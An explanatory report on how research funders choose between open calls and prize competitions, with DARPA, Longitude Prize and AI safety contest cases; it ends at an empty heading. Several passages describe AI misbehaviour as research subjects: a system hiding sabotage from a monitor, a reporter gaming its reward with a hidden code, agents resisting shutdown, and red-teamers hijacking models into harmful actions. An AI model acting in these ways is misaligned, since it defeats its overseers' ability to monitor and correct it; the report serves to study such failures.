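# Open Calls and Prize Competitions for Research: How Proposals Are Selected and Unproven Applicants Vetted

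## What are open calls and prize competitions, and how do they choose?

Open calls and prize competitions are two ways for a funder to pay for research by people it does not already know. In an open call, or request for proposals, the funder announces a subject and a budget, and anyone eligible may submit a research proposal. The funder selects some and pays for the work in advance. In a prize competition, or challenge prize, the funder promises money to whoever produces a specified result, or the best entry by a deadline, and pays after the work is done. Governments, charities and some companies run both.

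The alternative is closed or invited funding, where the funder's own staff decide whom to approach. Most American foundations seem to work this way. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Prize Philanthropy* (2021) quotes the president of Candid, an organisation that collects data on foundations, as saying that 70 percent of more than 87,000 active US foundations do not accept unsolicited proposals. That figure is at least five years old and counts foundations, not dollars. Many funders combine open and invited funding. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, does both "active" grantmaking, which includes pitching neglected projects to people who might take them on, and "passive" grantmaking, which means handling incoming proposals. Invitations save labour because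 staff assess only a few people, whom they often know, but they exclude anyone the staff have never heard of.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Smart data challenge prize literature review* distinguishes "challenge prizes", which are meant to bring about something new, from "recognition prizes" such as the Nobel, which honour past achievements. Some challenge prizes go to the first team to reach a target, as the $10 million Ansari X Prize did for the first private crewed spaceflight. More commonly, the money goes to whoever scores best at the deadline, according to Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026). Challenge Works runs prizes for a living, so it is not neutral about their merits. US law also allows "exposition" prizes, which bring a range of ideas to light and would presumably include essay contests.

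Histories of prize competitions usually start with the British longitude prize of 1714, offered for a way to determine a ship's position at sea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, US federal agencies adopted prizes after a 2010 act of Congress authorized all of them to run competitions, though experts regard prizes as a supplement to research grants, not a replacement.

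Hybrid competitions combine a final prize with funding for competitors along the way. A new Longitude Prize, for a quick test to tell bacterial from viral infections, opened in 2014, gave promising teams three rounds of seed money, and paid out £8 million in 2024. Grants, like prizes, can make payment depend on results. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a call open until January 2027, under its X-Labs programme, that ties every payment to documented progress, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*.

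### A proposal's route through an open call

In a hypothetical case, two statisticians at a university want £200,000 and two years to test whether a program that monitors an AI system for signs of sabotage still works once the system has learned to hide them. They have published on clinical trials for fifteen years but never on AI.

The funder's staff first check eligibility, which depends on the type of organisation, its country and whether the subject fits the call. A university usually passes. Staff may also reject weak applications at this point without consulting anyone outside the funder. This is called desk rejection. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, is trialling it as part of changes that begin in October 2026, partly because some of its calls attract very large numbers of applications.

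The next step is the expression of interest (EOI), a short first application that the funder uses to decide who may submit a full proposal. For its 2025 *Request for Proposals* on AI safety research, Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and expected to reply within two weeks. EOIs are meant to save work for both applicants and funders. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the NSF. At that rate, 500 full proposals would take 58,000 hours of researchers' time. If EOIs cut the field to 60, the full proposals would take about 7,000. The drawback is that the funder has to reject 440 ideas based on a few hundred words each.

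The statisticians get through and write a full proposal with a research plan, a timetable and a budget. The funder sends it to outside specialists, who return written comments and usually a score. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, uses at least two reviewers for each fellowship or larger grant. UKRI's reviewers judge a proposal against published criteria and do not typically compare it with others in the same call, so a strict reviewer and a generous one can give different marks to work of the same quality. UKRI's *Grant funding* guidance tells applicants to expect such discrepancies. Suppose one reviewer admires the pair's statistics, while another complains that they have missed most of the existing work on monitoring AI. At UKRI, applicants may respond to the reviewers' comments before the funding decision.

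A panel of experts meets to discuss and score the proposals and makes the decision. The Royal Society's panels generally have 10 to 20 members. According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, panel members weigh each application, its reviews and the applicant's response, agree on a score, and sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority for funding and the bottom tier is rejected. Funding for the middle tier depends on the remaining budget, and UKRI may choose among those proposals by finer banding, by strategic priorities or at random. Where tiers are impractical, UKRI ranks all the proposals and funds them in order until the money runs out. If the statisticians' proposal is in the middle tier, its chances depend partly on how many proposals are ranked above it and how much those cost.

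Some calls skip parts of this process. UKRI's "targeted" calls generally use a panel with no outside reviewers, and Open Philanthropy expected to decide on small grants from the written material and a short video call. Decision times vary accordingly. The Royal Society generally announces its decisions eight months after the deadline, while the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, offers a final decision within eight weeks.

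Before paying a grant, the funder carries out due diligence. It checks that the applicant is who they claim to be, that a lawful body can receive and account for the money, and that no financial or legal problem prevents the award. For a university, this is mostly paperwork. Open Philanthropy made all its awards conditional on legal checks before payment, and UKRI intends to add in-person verification, such as interviews, for riskier awards.

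Then the two sides sign an agreement that fixes the sum, the period and the reports due. It may also set milestones that the team must reach before the next payment. Under the NSF call, a team can receive up to $1.5 million for a first phase of 9 to 12 months, during which the agency makes a go/no-go decision. Only teams that pass can go on to receive up to $50 million a year. For the statisticians, a single report after twelve months would be more proportionate.

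### An entry's route through a prize

Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, a federal agency must publish the subject of the competition, who is eligible, how to register, the size of the prize and the basis on which it will choose the winner. The agency may not announce the prize until all the money for it has been appropriated or committed in writing. This rule matters to entrants because they spend their own time and money on the promise of a prize. Entrants must register and accept the risks of taking part. To win cash under this law, a company must be incorporated in the United States and a person must be a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. Judges may have no financial interest in an entrant and no family tie to one.

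Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, entered the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its entry was software that looks for security flaws in other software and repairs them automatically. For the semifinal, as DARPA (2024) reported, the organisers planted flaws in five widely used open-source programs, including the core of the Linux operating system. They ran nearly 40 entries on the same tasks, scored them with a public algorithm and verified the results. Team Atlanta finished in the top seven, and each of those teams qualified for $2 million and a year to improve its system before the final. To accept the money, a team had to agree to release its software under an open-source licence afterwards.

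In the August 2025 final, the seven systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta won $4 million, and the next two teams won $3 million and $1.5 million. Even a test scored by algorithm needs checking, since DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and had to correct the number.

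The published scoring was based on what the software did, not on the team's publications. Many prizes cannot score entries this way. In the Manchester Prize, a British competition for uses of AI, a panel weighed innovation, impact, commercial viability, safety and technical feasibility. This is fairly similar to what a grant panel does, except that the prize panel has finished or half-finished work to examine.

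### The two errors

Whoever chooses among proposals can err by rejecting one that would have succeeded (a false rejection) or by funding one that does not succeed (a false acceptance).

In a hypothetical call, a funder receives 500 proposals, of which 100 would succeed if funded, and it can afford 50. It picks reasonably well, and 30 of its 50 succeed, so it has made 20 false acceptances and 70 false rejections. Even perfect judgement would have left 50 good proposals unfunded, so the budget accounts for 50 of the false rejections and misjudgement for only 20. Rejections forced by the budget are common in practice. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that the European Research Council has to leave more than a third of its top-rated proposals unfunded.

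The funder will get to know its 20 failures well, because the grantees file reports and a trustee eventually asks about them. Not all of these grants were bad decisions, since research on an uncertain question will sometimes fail however well the funder chose. The 70 mostly leave no record, because without the money the work did not happen. A few of those applicants will find support elsewhere and do well, and the funder may hear of it, but they are not a representative sample of the people it turned away.

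Looking up rejected applicants years later is a limited check on a funder's decisions, because rejection itself affects what applicants do next. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a study of a funding competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The two groups were presumably of similar quality, and part of the gap arose because the rejected applicants stopped applying. So when a rejected applicant has achieved little, the funder cannot tell whether its judgment was correct or the rejection caused the poor record.

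This lopsided view probably makes funders cautious. A staff member who hears only about the failures has good reason to prefer familiar names, and Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that funders overlook equally good proposals from lesser-known researchers. A funder with a flexible budget can lower its bar and accept more visible failures in order to miss fewer good ideas. False acceptances are a much smaller risk for a prize that pays only for a proven result. Its unseen losses are the people who could have won but never entered, perhaps because they could not afford a year of unpaid work.

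### AI safety research and the unproven applicant

AI safety research looks for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as the question of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The work ranges from experiments to mathematics. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 areas, including finding inputs that make an AI system misbehave, testing whether safeguards hold against a system that tries to evade them, and reading a system's intentions from its internal workings.

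Funders in this field look beyond the people they know partly because they think the problems need skills from other disciplines. Open Philanthropy also said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do useful work, though this is an impression from its own grantmaking, not a measured result. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. It acknowledged that its list of topics leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, which is a fair reason to let applicants propose others. It also described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand for funding existed.

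More calls followed in 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* was open worldwide, and its larger grants started at $1 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving is now seeking founders for new safety organisations, with up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it.

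Calls like these attract "unproven" applicants, a word that covers three different situations. A new researcher has few or no publications, so the funder has little evidence of ability. An experienced researcher new to the field has shown plenty of ability, but nobody knows yet whether it will carry over. The invented statisticians belong in this group, as do Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who won a grant from the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, to apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI. A team without an institution may have excellent people but no legal body to hold the money, employ staff and answer for what goes wrong. A funder could learn a lot about a new researcher from a work sample, but not whether an informal group can run a payroll. Funders' invitations tend to blur these cases. The UK AI Security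 Institute's *The Alignment Project* notice welcomed applications "from everyone", including people just beginning to explore the subject, but then defined applicants as academic institutions, registered non-profits and companies. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund new organisations but warned that they would face more due diligence and a higher bar than other applicants.

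## When should a funder pay for a result, and when for a proposal?

A funder that pays for a proposal has to judge how promising the work is, and it loses its money if the work fails. With a prize, researchers decide for themselves whether their chances justify the effort, and they bear the loss if they fail. The funder still has to vet what they submit, but this is finished work instead of a plan.

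Prizes are not necessarily cheaper than grants. Suppose an attempt at a problem costs £100,000 and has a one in ten chance of success. A funder making grants would spend £1 million, on average, for each success. A team facing the same odds would need a prize of at least £1 million to expect its money back, so the funder would pay about the same either way. But a team may know its own odds better than the funder does, and a prize gives teams with poor odds good reason to stay away. A prize can also cost less if entrants want something besides the money, such as publicity or a product to sell.

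Under a research contract, a funder often cannot see how hard a researcher is working, and it cannot prove in court that the results were poor. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argued that a tournament with a fixed prize can solve both problems. Researchers work because they want to beat each other, and the sponsor gains nothing by disparaging the entries because it has to pay somebody. This protection applies only when the prize is for the best entry. If the prize is for reaching a target, the sponsor can keep its money by ruling that nobody has reached it, so entrants need a test that outsiders can check.

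### The conditions for a prize

To pay for a result, a funder has to be able to say in advance what would count as success. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) gives the example of InnoCentive, which ran hundreds of contests for firms with scientific problems, mostly in molecular biology and chemistry. InnoCentive helped each firm describe its problem and showed the description to a pool of 95,000 scientists. The winner typically received between $10,000 and $50,000. Terwiesch and Xu thought contests unsuitable for very complex problems whose parts depend on each other in unclear ways, because coordinating the work would cost too much. In their model, vague criteria also reduce effort, because luck plays a larger part in who wins when entrants cannot predict the sponsor's taste.

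Prizes suit problems where the funder knows what it wants someone to build, while grants are better for questions whose answer could go either way. The two statisticians from the earlier example want to find out whether a monitoring program still works once an AI system has learned to hide sabotage from it. If a funder offered a prize for a program that passes such a test, the statisticians would win nothing for showing convincingly that no program of this type could pass, although that finding might be worth more than another program.

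A prize also makes more sense when many people might solve the problem and the funder does not know which of them will. If only three laboratories have the right equipment, the funder can approach all three. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study of 166 InnoCentive problems in which success was related to attracting specialists with diverse scientific interests. Such a group is difficult to assemble by invitation.

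Finally, entrants must be able to pay for their attempts, which shuts out many of the people an open competition is supposed to reach. The Stanford University team that won DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles, described below, had about 50 members. DARPA's rules barred teams from charging their expenses to a government contract, and Stanford's main supporters were a Volkswagen research laboratory, a venture capital firm, Android and Red Bull. Two talented engineers with no employer and no savings could hardly have competed with that team.

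Funders can partly fix this by giving seed money to promising teams, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge. But seed money usually goes to teams that have already passed a stage, so a team with little money still has to pay for its first attempt. The more a funder spends on seed money, the more its prize resembles a staged grant, because the funder must again judge unfinished work and loses money when it guesses wrong.

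### How many entrants should a prize have?

Each extra entrant gives the funder another chance of an exceptional entry, but also lowers the other entrants' chances of winning, so they have less reason to work hard. Economists have disagreed about which effect matters more.

The trade-off is easiest to see in Terwiesch and Xu's model of a problem that people can solve only by trial and error. Each entrant pays for some number of trials and submits its best result. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the trials that anyone runs. If all entrants are equally able and each does what is best for itself, the number of trials that each one runs is

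m = A(n − 1) / (n²c)

where A is the prize, n is the number of entrants and c is the cost of one trial. With a prize of £100,000 and trials at £1,000 each, two entrants would run 25 trials each, or 50 in total. Ten entrants would run only 9 each, but 90 in total. With 20 entrants, each would run about 5, for a total of 95. A funder that wants only the best result benefits from the larger total, even though each entrant is doing less. The benefit shrinks quickly, though, because in this model the total has to double to produce the same improvement in the expected best result. Going from 10 entrants to 20 therefore gains the funder very little.

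In the same example, the cost of entry limits how many people compete. With ten entrants, each has a one in ten chance of winning £100,000, worth £10,000 on average, and spends £9,000 on trials, which leaves £1,000. If getting started costs more than this, perhaps because entrants have to buy equipment, somebody will drop out. If it costs £4,000, only five entrants can expect to break even. Terwiesch and Xu therefore suggest that a sponsor might do better by paying part of these costs, which is an economic argument for seed money, separate from fairness.

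Earlier models supported limiting entry. Taylor found that free entry was not optimal because each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, recommended as few as two contestants, enough to create competition while leaving each a good chance of winning. Terwiesch and Xu agree that limiting entry can be right when the sponsor cares about average performance, as a company does with its sales staff. But a research funder would usually prefer one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones to 101 good ones, and Terwiesch and Xu find that open entry is often best in that case.

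*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a later paper in the same journal, corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's argument that every entrant reduces effort as rivals join. It shows that some highly expert entrants may work harder, because the best of a larger group of rivals will probably be harder to beat. This strengthens the case for open entry.

### Evidence from programming contests

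*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular algorithm contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and an automated system scored their answers for correctness and speed. TopCoder split the programmers, typically several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20. Everyone in a division worked on the same problems but competed mainly against the others in their room.

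Room sizes varied partly because some people signed up and didn't appear. This is useful for research because groups of different sizes worked on the same problem for reasons that had little to do with the problem or the people. The researchers compared 9,661 room-and-problem combinations, covering 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, and adjusted for the programmers' skill ratings. Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people.

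Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. By that estimate, a room of 20 would average about 23 points, or 8 percent, less than a room of 15. The top score fell by only 0.9 points per extra competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Extra competitors therefore reduced effort, but this would have made little difference to a funder who needed only the winning program.

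The effect of adding competitors depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single area, such as simple mathematics, where good programmers know a standard method. The others combined several areas, and it was less clear how to approach them. One, about a three-a-side basketball game, required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it submitted a program that passed. Each extra competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on single-area problems and raised it by about 2.2 points on mixed ones. The difference between the two types is statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates it is calculated from (standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1).

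In a follow-up, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better, as expected from the correction to Terwiesch and Xu.

It's unclear how far this carries over to research. A TopCoder entrant spent only 75 minutes, and only about a third of the contests offered cash. Someone deciding whether to spend a year on an unpaid project would presumably care much more about the number of rivals. The study also compared rooms of similar size, so it gives little guidance on whether a prize should have 5 entrants or 200. For funders, the most useful finding is probably the contrast between standard and mixed problems. Extra entrants add little if everyone would use the same method, and the case for a wide competition is strongest when nobody knows which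 approach will work.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

To speed up the development of vehicles that could drive themselves over rough ground, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert in less than ten hours. According to DARPA (2006), a report to Congress, 106 teams applied and 15 vehicles set off on 13 March 2004. The best covered about seven miles, and nobody won the money. The next day, the agency announced another race (DARPA, 2014). It later raised the prize to $2 million.

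This time 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. The land permit and race logistics limited the field to 25 vehicles, so DARPA had to choose among applicants much as a grant funder would. It asked each team for a five-minute video of its vehicle, and at least two technical staff rated each of the 136 videos it received. Staff then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a standard course of about 200 metres. They invited 40 teams to an eight-day trial at a California racetrack. They also kept nine as alternates, visited them again three months later and admitted three. After the trial, 23 teams remained.

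DARPA's race over a 132-mile desert course began on 8 October 2005. Four of the 23 vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit. Officials stopped a fifth at sunset, and it finished the next day. Stanford's vehicle won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next. All but one of the 23 went farther than any vehicle had the year before. Besides the $2 million prize, DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the competition, including site visits, safety and tracking equipment, and preparing the route. A prize saves the funder from paying for failed research, but the test itself can be expensive.

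### The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance

The modern Longitude Prize addressed antibiotic resistance, which arises partly because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they do not help. It opened in 2014 with a call for an easy-to-use test that would diagnose an infection and guide the choice of antibiotic, according to *PA-AST Panel U-0501 cartridges*, the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the winning device. Nesta, a British innovation agency, and Innovate UK, a government funder, put up the £8 million, according to a press text from Uppsala University. Challenge Works, the part of Nesta formerly called Nesta Challenges, ran the competition.

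More than 250 teams entered over the following decade. Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, was announced as the winner on 12 June 2024. Its urine test detects a bacterial infection in 15 minutes and identifies effective antibiotics within 45, compared with a usual wait of two to three days, according to Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024). The test covers only urinary tract infections, which are part of the problem that inspired the prize.

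The winning team began in academic research on the mechanics of bacteria. It entered in 2015 as Rivendell Fluidics, two years before Astrego was founded, and used technology from a laboratory at Uppsala University. The organisers' team profile, Longitude Prize on AMR's *Sysmex Astrego AB*, credits the prize with turning the team towards a commercial product. If that's right, the prize mainly helped get existing science out of the laboratory, which is worth paying for but different from producing new science.

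### Criteria, judges and stages

The two competitions suggest that a prize's criteria should describe what an entry must do and leave the method open. DARPA required vehicles to drive themselves and to fit through the narrowest underpass, but it allowed wheels, treads or legs. It also circulated draft rules weeks before a conference in August 2004, where potential entrants could question them. This was sensible because an ambiguity discovered after a team has built its vehicle is expensive for the team.

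Most prizes need judges, unlike a race that a clock can decide. A committee led by Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, chose the winner of the revived Longitude Prize in 2024. One member wrote for the Science Museum that it was a relief the committee was unanimous, which suggests that even a fairly concrete target left room for disagreement. A funder that expects such disagreement should choose its judges before the entries arrive and tell entrants how the judges will weigh speed, accuracy, cost and ease of use.

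Judging in stages keeps costs down. DARPA's videos were cheap to assess, the site visits cost more, and the racetrack trial cost the most, so it made sense to reduce the field each time. DARPA reported that teams with high scores at each stage tended to do well in the race, but it could check this only for the teams it let through. Some of the 77 applicants that never reached a site visit might have improved enough to do well in the eight months between the application deadline and the race.

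The funder must also decide how to divide the money. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a single prize produces the most effort when all entrants are equally able. When abilities differ, weaker entrants may not try unless smaller prizes are within their reach. A funder hoping to attract newcomers therefore has a reason to offer several prizes, though this leaves less for the winner. Terwiesch and Xu also found that a payment that rises with the entry's quality can produce better results than a fixed sum, if the funder can measure quality.

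### Objections to prizes

Prizes lead many teams to do similar work, and most of them get nothing. In the numerical example above, ten entrants spend a total of £90,000 on trials to win £100,000, and the funder uses one result. Supporters of prizes argue that the extra work is worthwhile when entrants try different approaches, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. Losing work can also be useful to others. DARPA required every team to submit a technical paper and published the papers so that teams could learn from each other. Team DAD's vehicle stopped after 26 miles, but it carried a novel rotating laser system with 64 sensors, and the team was exploring military interest in it. I think the supporters' argument is right for uncertain problems but fairly weak for routine ones, where the TopCoder results suggest that extra entrants only discourage each other.

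Entrants may also meet the criterion without serving its purpose. A team that knew the Grand Challenge route could have prepared its vehicle for that stretch of desert, so DARPA closed the area to teams ten weeks before the race and revealed the exact route two hours before the start. At TopCoder, programmers could earn points after each contest by finding an input that made a rival's program fail, and they lost points if the attack did not work. Measures like these make cheating harder, but they don't broaden what the contest tests. After the 2005 race, DARPA acknowledged that vehicles still could not operate safely in all environments, such as city streets, and in 2007 it held another competition, the Urban Challenge.

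The most serious objection is that we have little evidence that prizes cause the progress that follows them. DARPA credits the competitive environment for the jump from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months, and one of its officers later called the teams' fresh thinking "the spark" for major advances in driverless vehicles. But research on these vehicles was already under way, and DARPA had funded other unmanned vehicles from the same budget line as the prize. The agency also called the 2004 race a success in its report on the event (DARPA, 2004), although nobody had won. It may have had good reasons, but it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure. The Uppsala researchers also had a promising technology already, and we do not know what they would have done with it without the prize.

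There is decent evidence that DARPA's prize brought newcomers into the field. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 teams that reached the racetrack in 2005, many in their own time, and DARPA said it later received numerous proposals from people who had never done business with it. These facts are much weaker evidence that the technology arrived sooner, or that $9.8 million in grants would have achieved less. Settling that would require funding similar problems with both prizes and grants and comparing the results. The TopCoder studies do not help, because every programmer in them was competing in a contest.

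## What have prizes for AI safety research produced?

Four competitions for AI safety research between 2022 and 2025 drew about 500 entries and paid roughly $645,000. Two asked for ideas, which experts had to read, and these produced some promising theory but no solution to the problems they set. The other two asked for datasets or benchmarks, which anyone could run, and these produced some useful tests of AI systems.

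| Competition | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid | What entrants submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | Proposed training methods |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–2023) | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | Datasets |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | 7 | About $66,000 | Essays, proofs and papers |
| SafeBench (2024–2025) | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | Benchmarks |

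### Contests for ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system answer questions honestly when it knows the answer. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In one of its examples, a system predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. A thief might block the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The system may hold information that the diamond is gone, so its owners train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions about the room. The reporter is meant to use that information, but it could instead learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever the person is right, so training could easily produce the wrong one.

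Entrants proposed training methods, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to find a counterexample to each, meaning a situation in which the method would produce the bad reporter. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples already on ARC's list, and $50,000 if it was also new to ARC and promising enough. ARC could add to the list during the contest, so late entrants might face a harder test than early ones.

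A small technical difference sometimes decided whether a proposal won a prize. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task. A bad reporter could still earn the reward by hiding a code in the phrasing of its answers. ARC gave an honourable mention to proposals that a simple code would defeat, and a prize to those that only a more elaborate code would defeat.

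The Alignment Research Center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize. The Center was pleased with the quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It also said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

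ELK remained unsolved after the contest. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then guessed there was a one in three chance that a full solution was possible. ARC later published a paper on a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, and described that problem as central to its approach to ELK. It is unclear whether any of the prize entries influenced this work.

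The AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy supported with a $75,000 grant, offered up to $100,000 to anyone who could make progress on two questions. One was about goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable system that will shut down when someone presses a button and won't try to prevent or cause that press. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts this kind of correction.

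The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Four judges handled the first round and three others the second. The judges' published comments show that some of the money rewarded understanding more than results. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework describing how systems acquire goals. The judge John Wentworth wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising", but praised the strong understanding it showed of one part of the problem.

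The shutdown contest produced more definite results. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for theorems showing that, under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then looked for a condition that a designer could safely drop, and proposed training agents to have no preference about when shutdown happens. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable-sounding requirements for indifference to shutdown conflict, because an agent that satisfies both has circular preferences among four actions. Nate Soares, a judge, expected this result to help analyse other proposals.

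Proofs are easier to judge than most conceptual work because a reader can check each step, but the judges still have to decide whether the assumptions are interesting. Thornley called his training method speculative and planned to keep working on it. The organisers do not seem to have published an account of what happened to the winning ideas.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest asked for new considerations that might change the funder's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and prizes ranging from $25,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a completed forecasting tournament. A contest like this can succeed without solving anything,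 but outsiders can judge it only if the funder explains which of its views changed.

### Contests for datasets and benchmarks

Language models usually improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results.

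One winning entry, Hindsight Neglect, tested whether models could tell if someone had been right to take a bet. Each question gave ten solved examples, in which good bets won and bad bets lost, followed by a bad bet that happened to win. Small models answered roughly at random, while many larger ones followed the pattern in the examples and wrongly answered that the bet was right to take.

Each entry needed at least 300 examples and a graph of how models of different sizes performed on them. The organisers reran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not pick examples to suit a model they had access to. They also hired crowd workers to answer a sample of the questions in each winning task, because a dataset with wrong answers marked as correct would almost certainly show larger models doing worse. Reviewers with relevant experience scored the entries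 from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including novelty and how harmful the failure could be. First-round entrants received feedback and could submit an improved version in the second round.

The organisers had planned up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded 11 third prizes and no second or grand prizes. Many entries showed larger models doing worse, but none gave compelling enough evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

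The trends were less general than they first appeared. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the 11 winning tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. When the researchers added one solved example to each question, the downward trend disappeared on those four tasks as well.

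On several tasks, though, the largest model did no better than the smallest, or barely better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues also found one task on which performance improved with size and then got worse. The prize is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more dangerous, but decent evidence that developers cannot safely predict a large model's behaviour from trends in smaller ones. We know this because the organisers released the data and helped with the follow-up study. That study was not a fully independent check, since Najoung Kim, one of its two lead authors, had also co-written the paper on the prize.

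SafeBench was a competition for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems. It opened in March 2024 with funding from Schmidt Sciences and closed to entries in February 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. A panel considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from systems improving on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

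Cybench, one of the top three, tests AI systems on 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. The US and UK government AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it when the Center for AI Safety announced the prize. This is the clearest practical use of any winning entry in the four contests. AgentDojo, another first-prize winner, measures whether attackers can hijack AI agents through the data those agents handle. Its authors had presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, before it won, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*.

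SafeBench therefore worked partly as a recognition prize. The competition was open while these teams were working, so the prize money may have encouraged them, but academic researchers have other reasons to publish a benchmark. A funder hoping for new projects should be cautious about crediting its prize for such entries' later success.

### Red-teaming competitions and plans for 2026

More recent competitions have paid people to find faults in AI systems, a practice known as red-teaming. The largest by number of attempts was probably a month-long challenge run in spring 2025 by the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out harmful actions, and that about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. The organisers paid $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per success, though many of the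 successful attacks may have been similar. Researchers later turned attacks from the competition into a benchmark, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena*.

In 2025, OpenAI challenged people to look for flaws in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Durner, a participant, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the challenge attracted more than 600 submissions. Staff from leading AI companies volunteered as judges, and fifteen teams presented their work at a closing symposium. One team supplied code for repeating its analysis, and its finding also held for another OpenAI model. Such a result is more useful to a developer than a single failure because it suggests a weakness that fixing one model won't remove.

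In 2026 the Corrigibility Research Fund, a small fund with a single manager, said it hoped to give more than $100,000 in prizes by the end of the year. The prizes are for the year's best research on corrigibility, including work already done. This avoids asking researchers to work unpaid on a question the funder chose.

### What did judging involve?

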